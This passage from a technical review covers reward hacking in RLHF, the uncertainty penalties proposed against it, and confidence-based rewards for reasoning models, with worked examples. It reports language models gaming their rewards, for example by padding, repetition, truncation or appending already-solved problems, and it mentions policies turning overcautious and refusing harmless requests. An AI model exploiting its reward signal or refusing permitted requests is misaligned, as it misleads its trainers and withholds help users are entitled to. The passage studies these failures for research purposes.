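Large penalties clearly hurt on average. But the researchers had tuned the other settings for λ = 0, which disadvantages the penalised versions, and using a single λ for all tasks obscures how much the penalty's effect varies between them. On Hopper, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 with data from a half-trained policy, and from 24.5 to 48.2 with random data. Choosing λ separately for just these two datasets would raise the D4RL average from 80.1 to about 86. The best competing average in the paper's comparison is 83.6, from VIPO, a 2025 method that uses a penalty.

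NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of the 7 with mediocre but fairly varied behaviour, and only 3 of the 15 with mediocre and narrow behaviour. In the mazes it averaged 28.8, while the best model-based competitor, which is conservative, averaged 64.9. These results show that good offline learning doesn't always need a penalty, but not that designers should stop using one.

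Two months later, Fang and colleagues argued that a proper penalty is still crucial. They cited an earlier energy-based method that penalised only the spread of predicted states and averaged just 35.3 when they ran it. That result supports penalising values rather than states, but it doesn't test whether a method with very long runs needs a penalty. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

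Anyone who uses the penalty still has to choose λ. Ni and colleagues chose their settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which they describe as common practice in offline benchmarks. A designer who turned to offline learning because such tests are dangerous would have to choose λ from the data alone.

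## A penalty for uncertainty about the reward model

In offline learning, the dynamics are usually the uncertain part of the problem, but for a language model it is the reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics are trivial because each action adds its token to the end of the text. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so designers train a reward model on human preferences and use its scores as the reward.

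### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), designers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

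The reward model usually turns scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ) )

where x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the answers. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons just as well.

Training against these scores favours answers that the reward model overrates, just as an offline agent favours pushes that its dynamics model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a strong "gold" reward model in place of human judges and a weaker "proxy" model to supply the training reward. The two scores diverged as training went on. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimisation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic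 Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, list excessive caution, off-target responses and repetitive text among its usual signs.

The reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, also with a gold model. They collected answers throughout the policy's training and separated those containing only tokens supported by the reward model's training data from those with at least one unsupported token. They then paired each answer with one from the initial language model and checked whether the reward model ranked the pair correctly. It was right 75.9% of the time for supported answers but only 58.1% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew as training continued.

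### Staying close to the starting model

The standard safeguard is a KL penalty. The language model maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π_ref is the language model before reinforcement learning. The penalty works token by token: each token costs β log(π/π_ref), and the costs add up over the answer. The best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). By the duality behind the action bonus, this objective also protects against a set of altered rewards, though hardly at all for answers that π_ref already writes often.

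Suppose π_ref writes a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always writes that answer has a KL divergence from π_ref of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, so switching to this policy increases the penalized reward if the answer scores more than 0.69 above the average for π_ref.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this safeguard can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough. Let q(t) be the chance that an answer from π_ref scores above t, and suppose that q(t) falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Now build a new policy that usually answers like π_ref but, with a small probability p, picks one of the answers that score above t. If μ is the average score under π_ref, then

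increase in average score ≥ p (t − μ)

KL divergence ≤ p log( 1/q(t) ).

If q(t) = 1/t², then with t = 10,000 and p = 1%, the average score rises by about 100 and the KL divergence is at most 0.18. With t = 1,000,000 and p = 0.1%, the score rises by about 1,000 and the KL divergence is at most 0.028. Continuing this pattern raises the score without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so no value of β prevents the score from growing this way.

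If the extreme scores are errors and real quality has upper and lower limits, average quality changes by at most p times the distance between those limits. The policy therefore gets an enormous reward but is about as good as the model it started from. This can't happen with normally distributed scores, because log(1/q(t)) grows roughly with the square of t and the penalty soon outweighs the gain.

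A real reward model gives only finite scores, so its reward can't grow without limit. The proof still matters in practice because it shows that a policy can exploit errors even when its KL divergence is small.

The penalty can also be so strict that it keeps the policy away from good answers that the reward model would score correctly. Dai and colleagues object that it measures distance from the starting model rather than from the data on which the reward model is reliable.

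### Three ways to combine several reward models

An ensemble can show where the reward is uncertain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, R_K that K reward models give to an answer:

- the mean, (1/K) Σ R_i
- the minimum, min R_i
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose that answer A scores 1.5 from all three models in an ensemble, while answer B scores 4, 3 and −1. B has the higher mean, 2, but its minimum is −1. Its variance is 14/3, so its score under the variance rule with λ = 0.5 is about −0.33. B therefore ranks above A by the mean but below A by the other two rules.

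Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity with distribution p, here the ensemble's scores with equal weight. An adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but has to pay β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The resulting reward is

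r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

For answer B with β = 1, the adversary puts 97.6% of the weight on the model that gave −1. The average score falls to −0.90, the KL term is 0.97, and their sum is 0.07.

To see how this relates to the variance rule, write μ for the mean and σ² for the variance. When σ is small compared with β,

E[ exp(−r/β) ] ≈ exp(−μ/β) ( 1 + σ²/(2β²) )

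and since log(1 + z) is close to z for small z,

r̃ ≈ μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if p is a normal distribution. As β grows, the variance term disappears and leaves the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum.

The last column below shows how often the trained policy would write B if it could only write A or B, π_ref wrote them equally often, and the KL penalty also had β = 1.

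| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | 2.00 | 62% |
| Exact formula | 1.50 | 0.07 | 19% |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.50 | −0.33 | 14% |
| Minimum | 1.50 | −1.00 | 8% |

The variance rule is a good approximation only when β is large. At β = 10, it gives B a score of 1.77, and the exact formula gives 1.76. At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives −21.3, while the exact formula gives −0.89. The exact formula also ranks B first once β exceeds about 4.9.

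Even at β = 1, the approximation can fall below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1 when they estimate the variance, which raises B's variance to 7 and lowers its score to −1.5. They point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value below the minimum. They still recommend the variance rule as the default, because a small ensemble gives poor estimates of the terms the rule leaves out. The variance estimate is also rough, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

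The formula removes the need to set λ separately only if the adversary and the KL penalty use the same β, as Hahami and colleagues assume for simplicity. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref but weakens the adversary, which reduces protection against uncertain scores. A designer who wants both safeguards to be strong therefore needs a separate setting for each.

With a different starting point, the derivation can also make uncertainty raise the reward. If the designer asks which answers are probable given that everything turned out well, the signs flip and the formula becomes β log E[exp(r/β)]. This scores B at 3.22, for the same reason that Levine's version of the soft value overrated a gamble. The paper is theoretical and doesn't compare the rules in training, so evidence for them must come from other work.

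### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Coste and colleagues tested the rules against a simulated true reward, and also added wrong labels to the preference data. Both the minimum and the variance rule reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The members of an ensemble often made the same mistakes, which the policy could still exploit.

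Suppose a padded answer C scores 5, 5 and 4.8 because all three reward models learned to overrate length. Its mean is 4.93, its minimum is 4.8, and its variance is so small that the penalty is less than 0.01. C ranks far above A and B under every rule. Training the models from different random starting points does little to correct this if the preference data contain the bias. Hahami and colleagues report that Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

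A later experiment raises further doubts about using disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained five reward models on ordinary preference data and measured how much they disagreed on other material. The models disagreed roughly as much on English chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, although they should have been much less reliable outside chat.

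### Getting the uncertainty from one reward model

An ensemble of large reward models also takes a lot of memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore estimated the uncertainty from a single model. A reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The embedding draws on everything the language model learned from its huge training text, while the weights depend on the much smaller preference dataset. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the weights as the main source of error and estimate the uncertainty as

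u(x, y) = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ),  M = cI + Σ e_i e_iᵀ

where the sum runs over all the answers in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, and b and c are constants. Suppose the embedding has two features. One hundred training answers have only the first feature, one has only the second, and c is 1. Then M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. For a new answer with the first feature, u is 0.10b, and for one with the second it is 0.71b, about seven times as much. The theorem behind this estimate assumes an infinitely wide network.

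Their method, AdvPO, then uses the estimate in an unusual way. Instead of penalising each answer separately, it looks for the single set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, within the range that the data allow. The penalty on the average score is

b √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

where g is the difference between the average embedding of the policy's answers and that of some acceptable reference answers. This is less pessimistic because the same wrong weights have to apply to every answer. If the weight on formality is too high, for example, formal answers score too much but informal ones score too little, and the errors partly cancel. A separate penalty for each answer assumes the worst about both.

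The first tests, on models with 7 billion parameters, used a 13-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward. The uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew, and it tracked that gap better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. Under PPO, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, but AdvPO kept the gold score high.

Zhang and colleagues then trained on real human preferences and compared the resulting answers. GPT-4's verdicts depended noticeably on which answer came first, so the researchers combined them with human labelling. When summarising online posts, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. In dialogue, it won 31%, lost 20% and tied the rest. Much of the large gain in summarisation came from the high-quality reference answers, since AdvPO won 55% and lost 39% against a version of PPO that used them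 too. Penalising answers jointly also helped. Against a method that used the same uncertainty estimate to penalise each answer separately, AdvPO won 67% and lost 30% in summarisation, and won 36% and lost 24.5% in dialogue.

Sun and colleagues also use a single reward model, called PURM, but train it to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer's reward. To predict which of two answers people prefer, PURM averages the Bradley–Terry formula over both reward distributions. If one answer leads by 2 points on average and that lead has a standard deviation of 3, the predicted chance that people prefer it drops from 88% to about 72%. Training therefore reduces σ where the predicted preferences are right and increases it where they are wrong.

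The penalty isn't σ itself but how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers, averaged over many of them. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

√( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) × exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / ( 4(σ₁² + σ₂²) ) ),

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Suppose the other answers all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with mean 4 then has an overlap of 0.52 if its σ is 3, and 0.14 if its σ is 1, so greater uncertainty does mean a larger penalty. But an ordinary answer with mean 0 and σ of 1 has an overlap of 1, the highest possible. The formula thus penalises average answers most, and hardly touches an answer that the model confidently overrates.

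It nevertheless worked better than the ensembles in training. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on dialogue prompts, and GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with GPT-4o's. The win rate before training was 14.6%.

| Reward used in training | Best win rate | Training step of best result |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
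| Five models, minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five models, variance rule | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM with penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly changed the best result. PURM's advantage probably didn't come from more accurate scores. The mean of the five models was slightly more accurate than PURM on a standard test, and PURM without the penalty did about as well as the standard reward model. The policy trained with the standard model also refused some harmless requests that the PURM-trained policy answered.

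### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Miao and colleagues try to prevent shared errors by restricting what the reward model can learn. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short code, and training penalizes the information the code keeps, much as Robust Predictable Control penalizes the use of sensor information. The penalty should lead the model to keep features that predict human preference and drop incidental ones.

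When they looked at the codes, answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from those of the starting model. Miao and colleagues therefore add a penalty for this distance, which they call IBL:

√( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) )

where s is the code of the new answer, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes of the starting model's answers. With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. Like the KL penalty, it keeps the policy near the starting model, but it compares codes, not tokens. A rewording that changes every token but not the code costs nothing.

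The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The "helpful" prompts are ordinary requests, and the "harmless" prompts test whether the model avoids harmful answers. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM with the IBL penalty won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Helpful prompts | Harmless prompts |
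|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 6.4 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9 / 13.6 | 57.2 / 10.5 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 45.5 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 14.9 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 50.3 / 15.9 | 56.5 / 10.8 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |

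The KL penalty made both reward models harder to beat on the harmless prompts and easier to beat on the helpful ones. This fits the criticism that it prevents hacking but makes answers less useful, though a smaller β might have reduced usefulness less. The IBL penalty helped a lot on the harmless prompts but added little on the helpful ones, because InfoRM alone already avoided most of the hacking there.

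No ensemble rule was consistently the best. The minimum was the hardest to beat on Llama 2, but the mean was the hardest to beat on Mistral and Qwen models of about the same size. On the helpful prompts with Mistral, for example, InfoRM with IBL won 47.5% of comparisons against the mean and 61.9% against the minimum.

Dai and colleagues' stricter method, BSPO, gives the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data don't support, much as MOReL sends an agent to HALT when it enters an unknown region. If the policy uses only supported tokens, BSPO leaves their values unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that training with BSPO converges to the best such policy. An ensemble penalty, by contrast, also changes the scores of familiar answers whenever the ensemble's members disagree about them.

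### Changing less where scores are noisy

Another option is to leave the scores alone and vary the strength of the KL penalty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and found that they gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. (Some of that spread may be harmless, because a constant added to all of a model's scores doesn't affect its rankings.) Their method multiplies the KL cost of each answer by the variance of its score:

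E[ R(y) − β σ²(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

where R(y) is the average score of the answer. The best policy under this objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (R(y) − ν) / (β σ²(y)) − 1 )

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula that Banerjee and colleagues print leaves out ν, so their version would change if someone added 10 to every score. With ν included, an answer becomes more likely than under π_ref exactly when R − βσ² is greater than ν. The method therefore picks answers to encourage in the same way as the variance rule, with λ = β.

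Banerjee and colleagues prove that a related method is less likely than its ordinary counterpart to produce a policy worse than the starting one. They trained 80 policies with the variance weighting and 80 without it for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. For GPT-2 with the ten reward models, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the weighting reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%. The share also fell in the other six combinations, from 36% to 7% in one but only from 48% to 41% in another. The average true reward didn't change significantly in any of the seven.

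These tests involve noise more than reward hacking. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero. In six of the seven combinations, a language model gave a range of plausible scores for each text, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, its errors don't average out to zero, and its scores can be wrong even when their variance is low.

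*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states a similar assumption explicitly. It assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of how much an ensemble of Q-networks disagrees about an action and how much annotators disagree about its reward. The method reduces the weight of a reward when either kind of disagreement occurs. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds. Those tests used simulated annotators and no language models, so they don't show whether the assumption holds for human preferences about text.

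### Who judged the answers

Only Zhang and colleagues' final comparisons included human judgement of the trained models' answers. Their earlier tests, like those of Gao, Coste, Dai, Banerjee and their colleagues, used a "gold" reward model to simulate the true reward. Researchers can then measure reward hacking at every step of training, but the gold model can share the proxy's biases. If both overrate padded answers, the gold score will rise with the padding and the test won't detect the hacking.

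Sun et al. and Miao et al. used language models as judges, which raises the same concern. Miao et al. used GPT-4 both to identify the hacked answers and to decide the win rates, so the two results are not independent evidence. The policies these groups trained had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to today's much larger models.

### Good answers that look uncertain

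An uncertainty penalty doesn't distinguish a bad answer that two reward models overrate from a good answer that a single model underrates. Suppose an unusual but correct proof scores 5, 4 and 0. Its mean is 3, but its exact score at β = 1 is 1.07 and its minimum is 0, so every rule except the mean ranks it below the ordinary answer A, which scores 1.5. If the two high scores are right, the penalty steers the policy away from an answer about three times as good as A.

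How often this happens depends on the strength of the penalty. Sun and colleagues got their best results with a penalty weight of 10, but at 50 the policy explored too little and failed to learn a stable strategy. Dai and colleagues' method would exclude a good answer because of a single unsupported token, even though their proxy still ranked more than half of the unsupported answers correctly. Win rates measure only the net effect of avoiding bad answers and losing good ones.

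A designer could use the uncertainty to ask for help instead of lowering the reward. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model for judgement. New human comparisons could serve the same purpose. Either could spare the unusual proof a penalty if the reward models disagreed only because they had seen too few like it. But some disagreement is aleatoric, because people differ about jokes, style and politics. More comparisons wouldn't remove it, and penalising it favours answers that nobody dislikes over answers that some people would like best.

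## Language models rewarded for confidence or for calibrated confidence

Some tasks, such as maths problems with known solutions and code with tests, need no reward model because a program can check the answer. Training on such tasks usually gives the language model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward contains few errors, but somebody has to supply the answers or tests. In 2025 several groups trained without supplied answers or tests and rewarded the model for being certain of its own output. Another group used known answers to reward the model for accurately stating how likely it was to be right.

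### Two measures of certainty

Before each token, a language model computes a probability distribution p_t over its whole vocabulary. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward an answer of T tokens with minus the average entropy of these distributions:

R(y) = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t)

They call the method RENT. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a reward called self-certainty, which is the average KL divergence of the uniform distribution U from the model's distribution:

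R(y) = (1/T) Σ KL( U ‖ p_t )

Their method is called Intuitor. Up to a constant, RENT's reward is the same KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. The two rewards differ mostly in how much weight they give to unlikely tokens. For a vocabulary of four tokens and the lopsided distribution from the first section, with one probability of 0.97 and three of 0.01, RENT's reward is −0.168 and Intuitor's is 2.08. If the three small probabilities each shrink to 0.001, RENT's reward rises to −0.024, close to its maximum of zero. Intuitor's reward, which has no maximum, rises to 3.80.

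Both methods train with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An answer to a hard question can therefore become more likely even if its certainty is low, as long as it is more certain than the model's other answers to that question.

### What the models gained

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions covering school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH500, AMC and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Scores rose in all 30 combinations. The most striking gain was on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 11.0% to 27.0%. As a control, they also trained each model with a reward only for putting the answer in the right format. RENT beat this control in 25 of the 30 combinations.

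However, on every set except GSM8K, the models trained on the same questions they were tested on. They never saw the answers, but the results still don't show how they would do on new questions. On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, RENT beat the format reward on only three of the six models, and only Mistral-7B improved much, from 38.1% to 49.2%.

A second control gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a random reward of 0 or 1 for each answer. The model's average over the five sets rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, compared with 57.7% for RENT. A reward with no information in it therefore produced about a third of RENT's gain on this model.

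Zhao and colleagues tested Intuitor more strictly, training on 7,500 maths problems and testing on different ones, as well as on programming tasks. The table compares Intuitor with GRPO, which used an answer key, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Test | Before training | Answer key | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
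| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came within a few points of training with the answer key on maths, which is impressive for a method that uses no answers. The improvement on programs is more surprising, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor taught the model to reason at length before writing code. But this gain depended on the weight of the KL penalty that kept the model near its starting point. Without the penalty, the LiveCodeBench score was 8.1%, lower than before training. The gain also didn't appear on OLMo-2, a model from another family, which scored 2.8% whether it was trained with Intuitor or the answer key.

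Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, went further and trained on a single question for 10 steps. They put the entropy directly in the loss instead of the reward. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six tests rose from 29.2% to 51.1%, about as high as the best of the models trained with answer keys in their comparison. The example they give of a training question is about wind pressure on a sail. (Its recorded answer, 12.8 miles per hour, isn't even right. The correct figure is about 12.7.)

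Ten training steps on one question can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Gao and colleagues also needed an answer key to choose the question, because they looked for ones the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Average scores varied by up to a factor of two between training runs with identical settings, and the researchers chose the training temperature for its high peak scores. Llama-3.1-8B barely improved, from 23.6% to 24.3%, and a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning got worse, from 44.1% to 39.1%.

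### The robustness argument in reverse

The action entropy bonus gives the worst case over a set of altered rewards. Rewarding certainty means subtracting entropy, which turns that argument round. Consider a single decision among A actions, and allow any altered reward r′ for which α log Σ exp( (r′(a) − r(a)) / α ) is at most α log A + ε. This mirrors the earlier set, with raises in place of cuts. The inequality between entropy and log-sum-exp then gives

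E[r′] − E[r] ≤ α log Σ exp( (r′(a) − r(a)) / α ) − α H(π)

highest possible E[r′] = E[r] − α H(π) + α log A + ε.

The choice r′(a) = r(a) + α log π(a) + α log A + ε reaches this maximum. Expected reward minus α times the entropy is therefore, up to a constant, the best case over the set, where a helper rather than an adversary adjusts the rewards after seeing the policy.

In the earlier slot machine example, where the arms are worth 2 and 1, α = 1 and ε = 0, always pulling arm 1 has a best case of 2.69. Pulling it 73% of the time has a best case of 1.84, and pulling each arm half the time has a best case of 1.50. The policy that had the lowest worst case of the three therefore scores highest under the new objective.

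RENT and Intuitor drop the task reward. With r set to zero, always pulling arm 1 and always pulling arm 2 both have the minimum entropy, so the objective scores them equally even though one arm gives twice the task reward. The arm the agent settles on depends on its initial policy. The worst-case guarantees of maximum-entropy RL therefore do not apply to these methods, which can help only if the model's existing preferences are right.

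### Sharpening what the model already believes

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what happens to those preferences. Their main proof concerns a related reward that gives 1 point to every answer that agrees with the model's most common answer. Let p be the probability of that answer. If each round of training finds the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β towards the previous round's policy, then

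p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

With β = 1, a probability of 40% grows to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real training takes only part of each step but moves in the same direction. If the most common answer is right, the model soon gives it nearly every time. But if 40% of its answers share the same mistake and 30% are correct, the correct share falls to about 3% after three rounds.

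This explains how a model can improve without learning anything new. If a model answers correctly in 45% of attempts, but its most common answer is correct on 60% of the questions, complete sharpening raises its accuracy from 45% to 60% and no further. Confidence tracks correctness when the model's errors are scattered and its correct answers agree, but not when many samples repeat one misconception or the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

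A KL penalty towards the original model, rather than the previous round's model, would stop the process after one such multiplication. But β is usually tiny, and at β = 0.005 the factor would be e²⁰⁰, too large to impose a practical limit.

He and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems, with a reward for certainty. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was correct. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

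The effect on other problems was less predictable. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most certain answer was usually wrong, then tested it on two others. It learned to solve both, even though training had reinforced its errors on the practice problems. A general shift towards more decisive answers could explain this, because it would help on any problem where the model's most certain answer was correct.

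### Repetition, brevity and collapse

He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 maths problems with five different rewards for certainty or agreement. At first, training with the agreement reward worked as well as training with an answer key. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually led to the same decline. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

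How the model failed depended on how the reward measured certainty. When the reward used the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, the model learned to give very short answers because longer ones tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer 0.003%.

RENT's reward uses average entropy per token, so the model can raise it by padding its output with predictable tokens. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5 nats, the reward is −0.5. Adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each raises it to about −0.06. Similarly, an agent rewarded for familiar states could earn reward by doing nothing in an environment that changed little on its own. A language model's output becomes part of its context, so it can make that context predictable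 by repeating itself.

Zhao and colleagues saw this most clearly when they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to minimise entropy. After a few updates, it produced the same character whatever the prompt. Much of the difference from RENT's results is probably because this model already repeated itself often before training, whereas RENT tested models that had learned to follow instructions. A stronger 3-billion-parameter base model initially did as well with the entropy reward as with Intuitor, but its performance then declined steadily with the entropy reward and stayed level with Intuitor.

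Intuitor is more stable, but it can still fail. With the original settings, a model with 7 billion parameters solved the problem and then started on an unrelated one, so the researchers had to simplify the prompt and lower the learning rate. The method also failed to improve the near-zero accuracy of a Llama base model. In another test, a fixed copy of the starting model measured the certainty. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to add an already solved problem to each answer, which raised its score but ruined its accuracy. Letting the evolving model measure its own certainty prevented this in that test. But Intuitor's main runs on the two smaller models lasted only 58 updates, and He and colleagues found that self-certainty also degrades eventually, though more slowly than most of the alternatives.

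The amount of data mattered more than most settings. With updates fixed at 600, He and colleagues found that training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved the model's scores on other tests even when the problems were chosen because its most common answer was wrong. Their explanation is that a small set changes the model only locally. By the end of training, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which seems too small a difference to explain such different results. Whatever the reason, the AIME and AMC sets on which RENT did well have only 30 and 83 problems, so those successes don't conflict with the later failures.

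Collapse can be useful for comparing models. He et al. trained seven models with the agreement reward until almost none of the rewards matched the true answers. Models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training with an answer key. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens that training with an answer key did, and it needed no answers.

### Writing programs

Code is a natural place to try these rewards because good tests are often missing. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, using four certainty rewards and, for comparison, GRPO with real tests. With RENT's reward, the model reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4% it reached with GRPO after 100, but then declined. Self-certainty did worst in the long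 run, with 9.3% after 200 steps.

Here the models became certain by shortening their answers, which fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 over 100 steps. Answers from the model trained with tests still had about 5,300 tokens. A model that starts with long, hesitant reasoning can raise its average certainty by cutting the hesitant parts, so the formula that led to padding elsewhere led to shorter answers here. The remaining text was also more repetitive.

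The confidence scores also became much less useful for telling correct programs from incorrect ones. After 105 steps with the self-certainty reward, the model was more confident in both groups, and their scores overlapped more than after training with tests. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500, where confidence separated right from wrong answers better after training with Intuitor than after training with the answer key. The two studies differ in task, model and length of training, so Intuitor evidently doesn't always produce this separation.

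Certainty training might still be useful as a first stage before training with tests or an answer key. Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to real tests after 50 steps and reached 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from using tests throughout. When they switched after 105 steps, another 40 steps with tests brought the model only to 12.0%. On maths, Zhao and colleagues got 67.2% on MATH500 from one pass with Intuitor followed by one with the answer key, against 64.4% from two passes with the key, a difference of 14 questions out of 500.

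### Entropy when the answers are checked

Entropy also falls in training with an answer key, because the reward doesn't encourage the model to keep alternatives once it has found a correct answer, and the updates favour the correct answers that it already writes often. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the entropy measure fell from 1.05 to 0.92 with real tests, compared with final values of 0.10 to 0.21 with certainty rewards. GRPO needs some variety to learn, because a question provides no signal when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. An action entropy bonus can restore variety, but its weight, α, is hard to set when there are many tokens to choose from. Suppose that one token is worth 1 and 100,000 others are worth 0. The best policy with a bonus picks the right token 99.98% of the time at α = 0.05, but only 18% of the time at α = 0.1, because the small probabilities of the wrong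 tokens add up. Higher entropy also isn't a sign of better reasoning by itself. In He and colleagues' comparison, base models had higher entropy, lower scores and earlier collapses than fine-tuned versions from the same families.

### Scoring stated confidence against the outcome

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that a reward becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. One way to use a model's confidence without this weakness is to check it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

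R = c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

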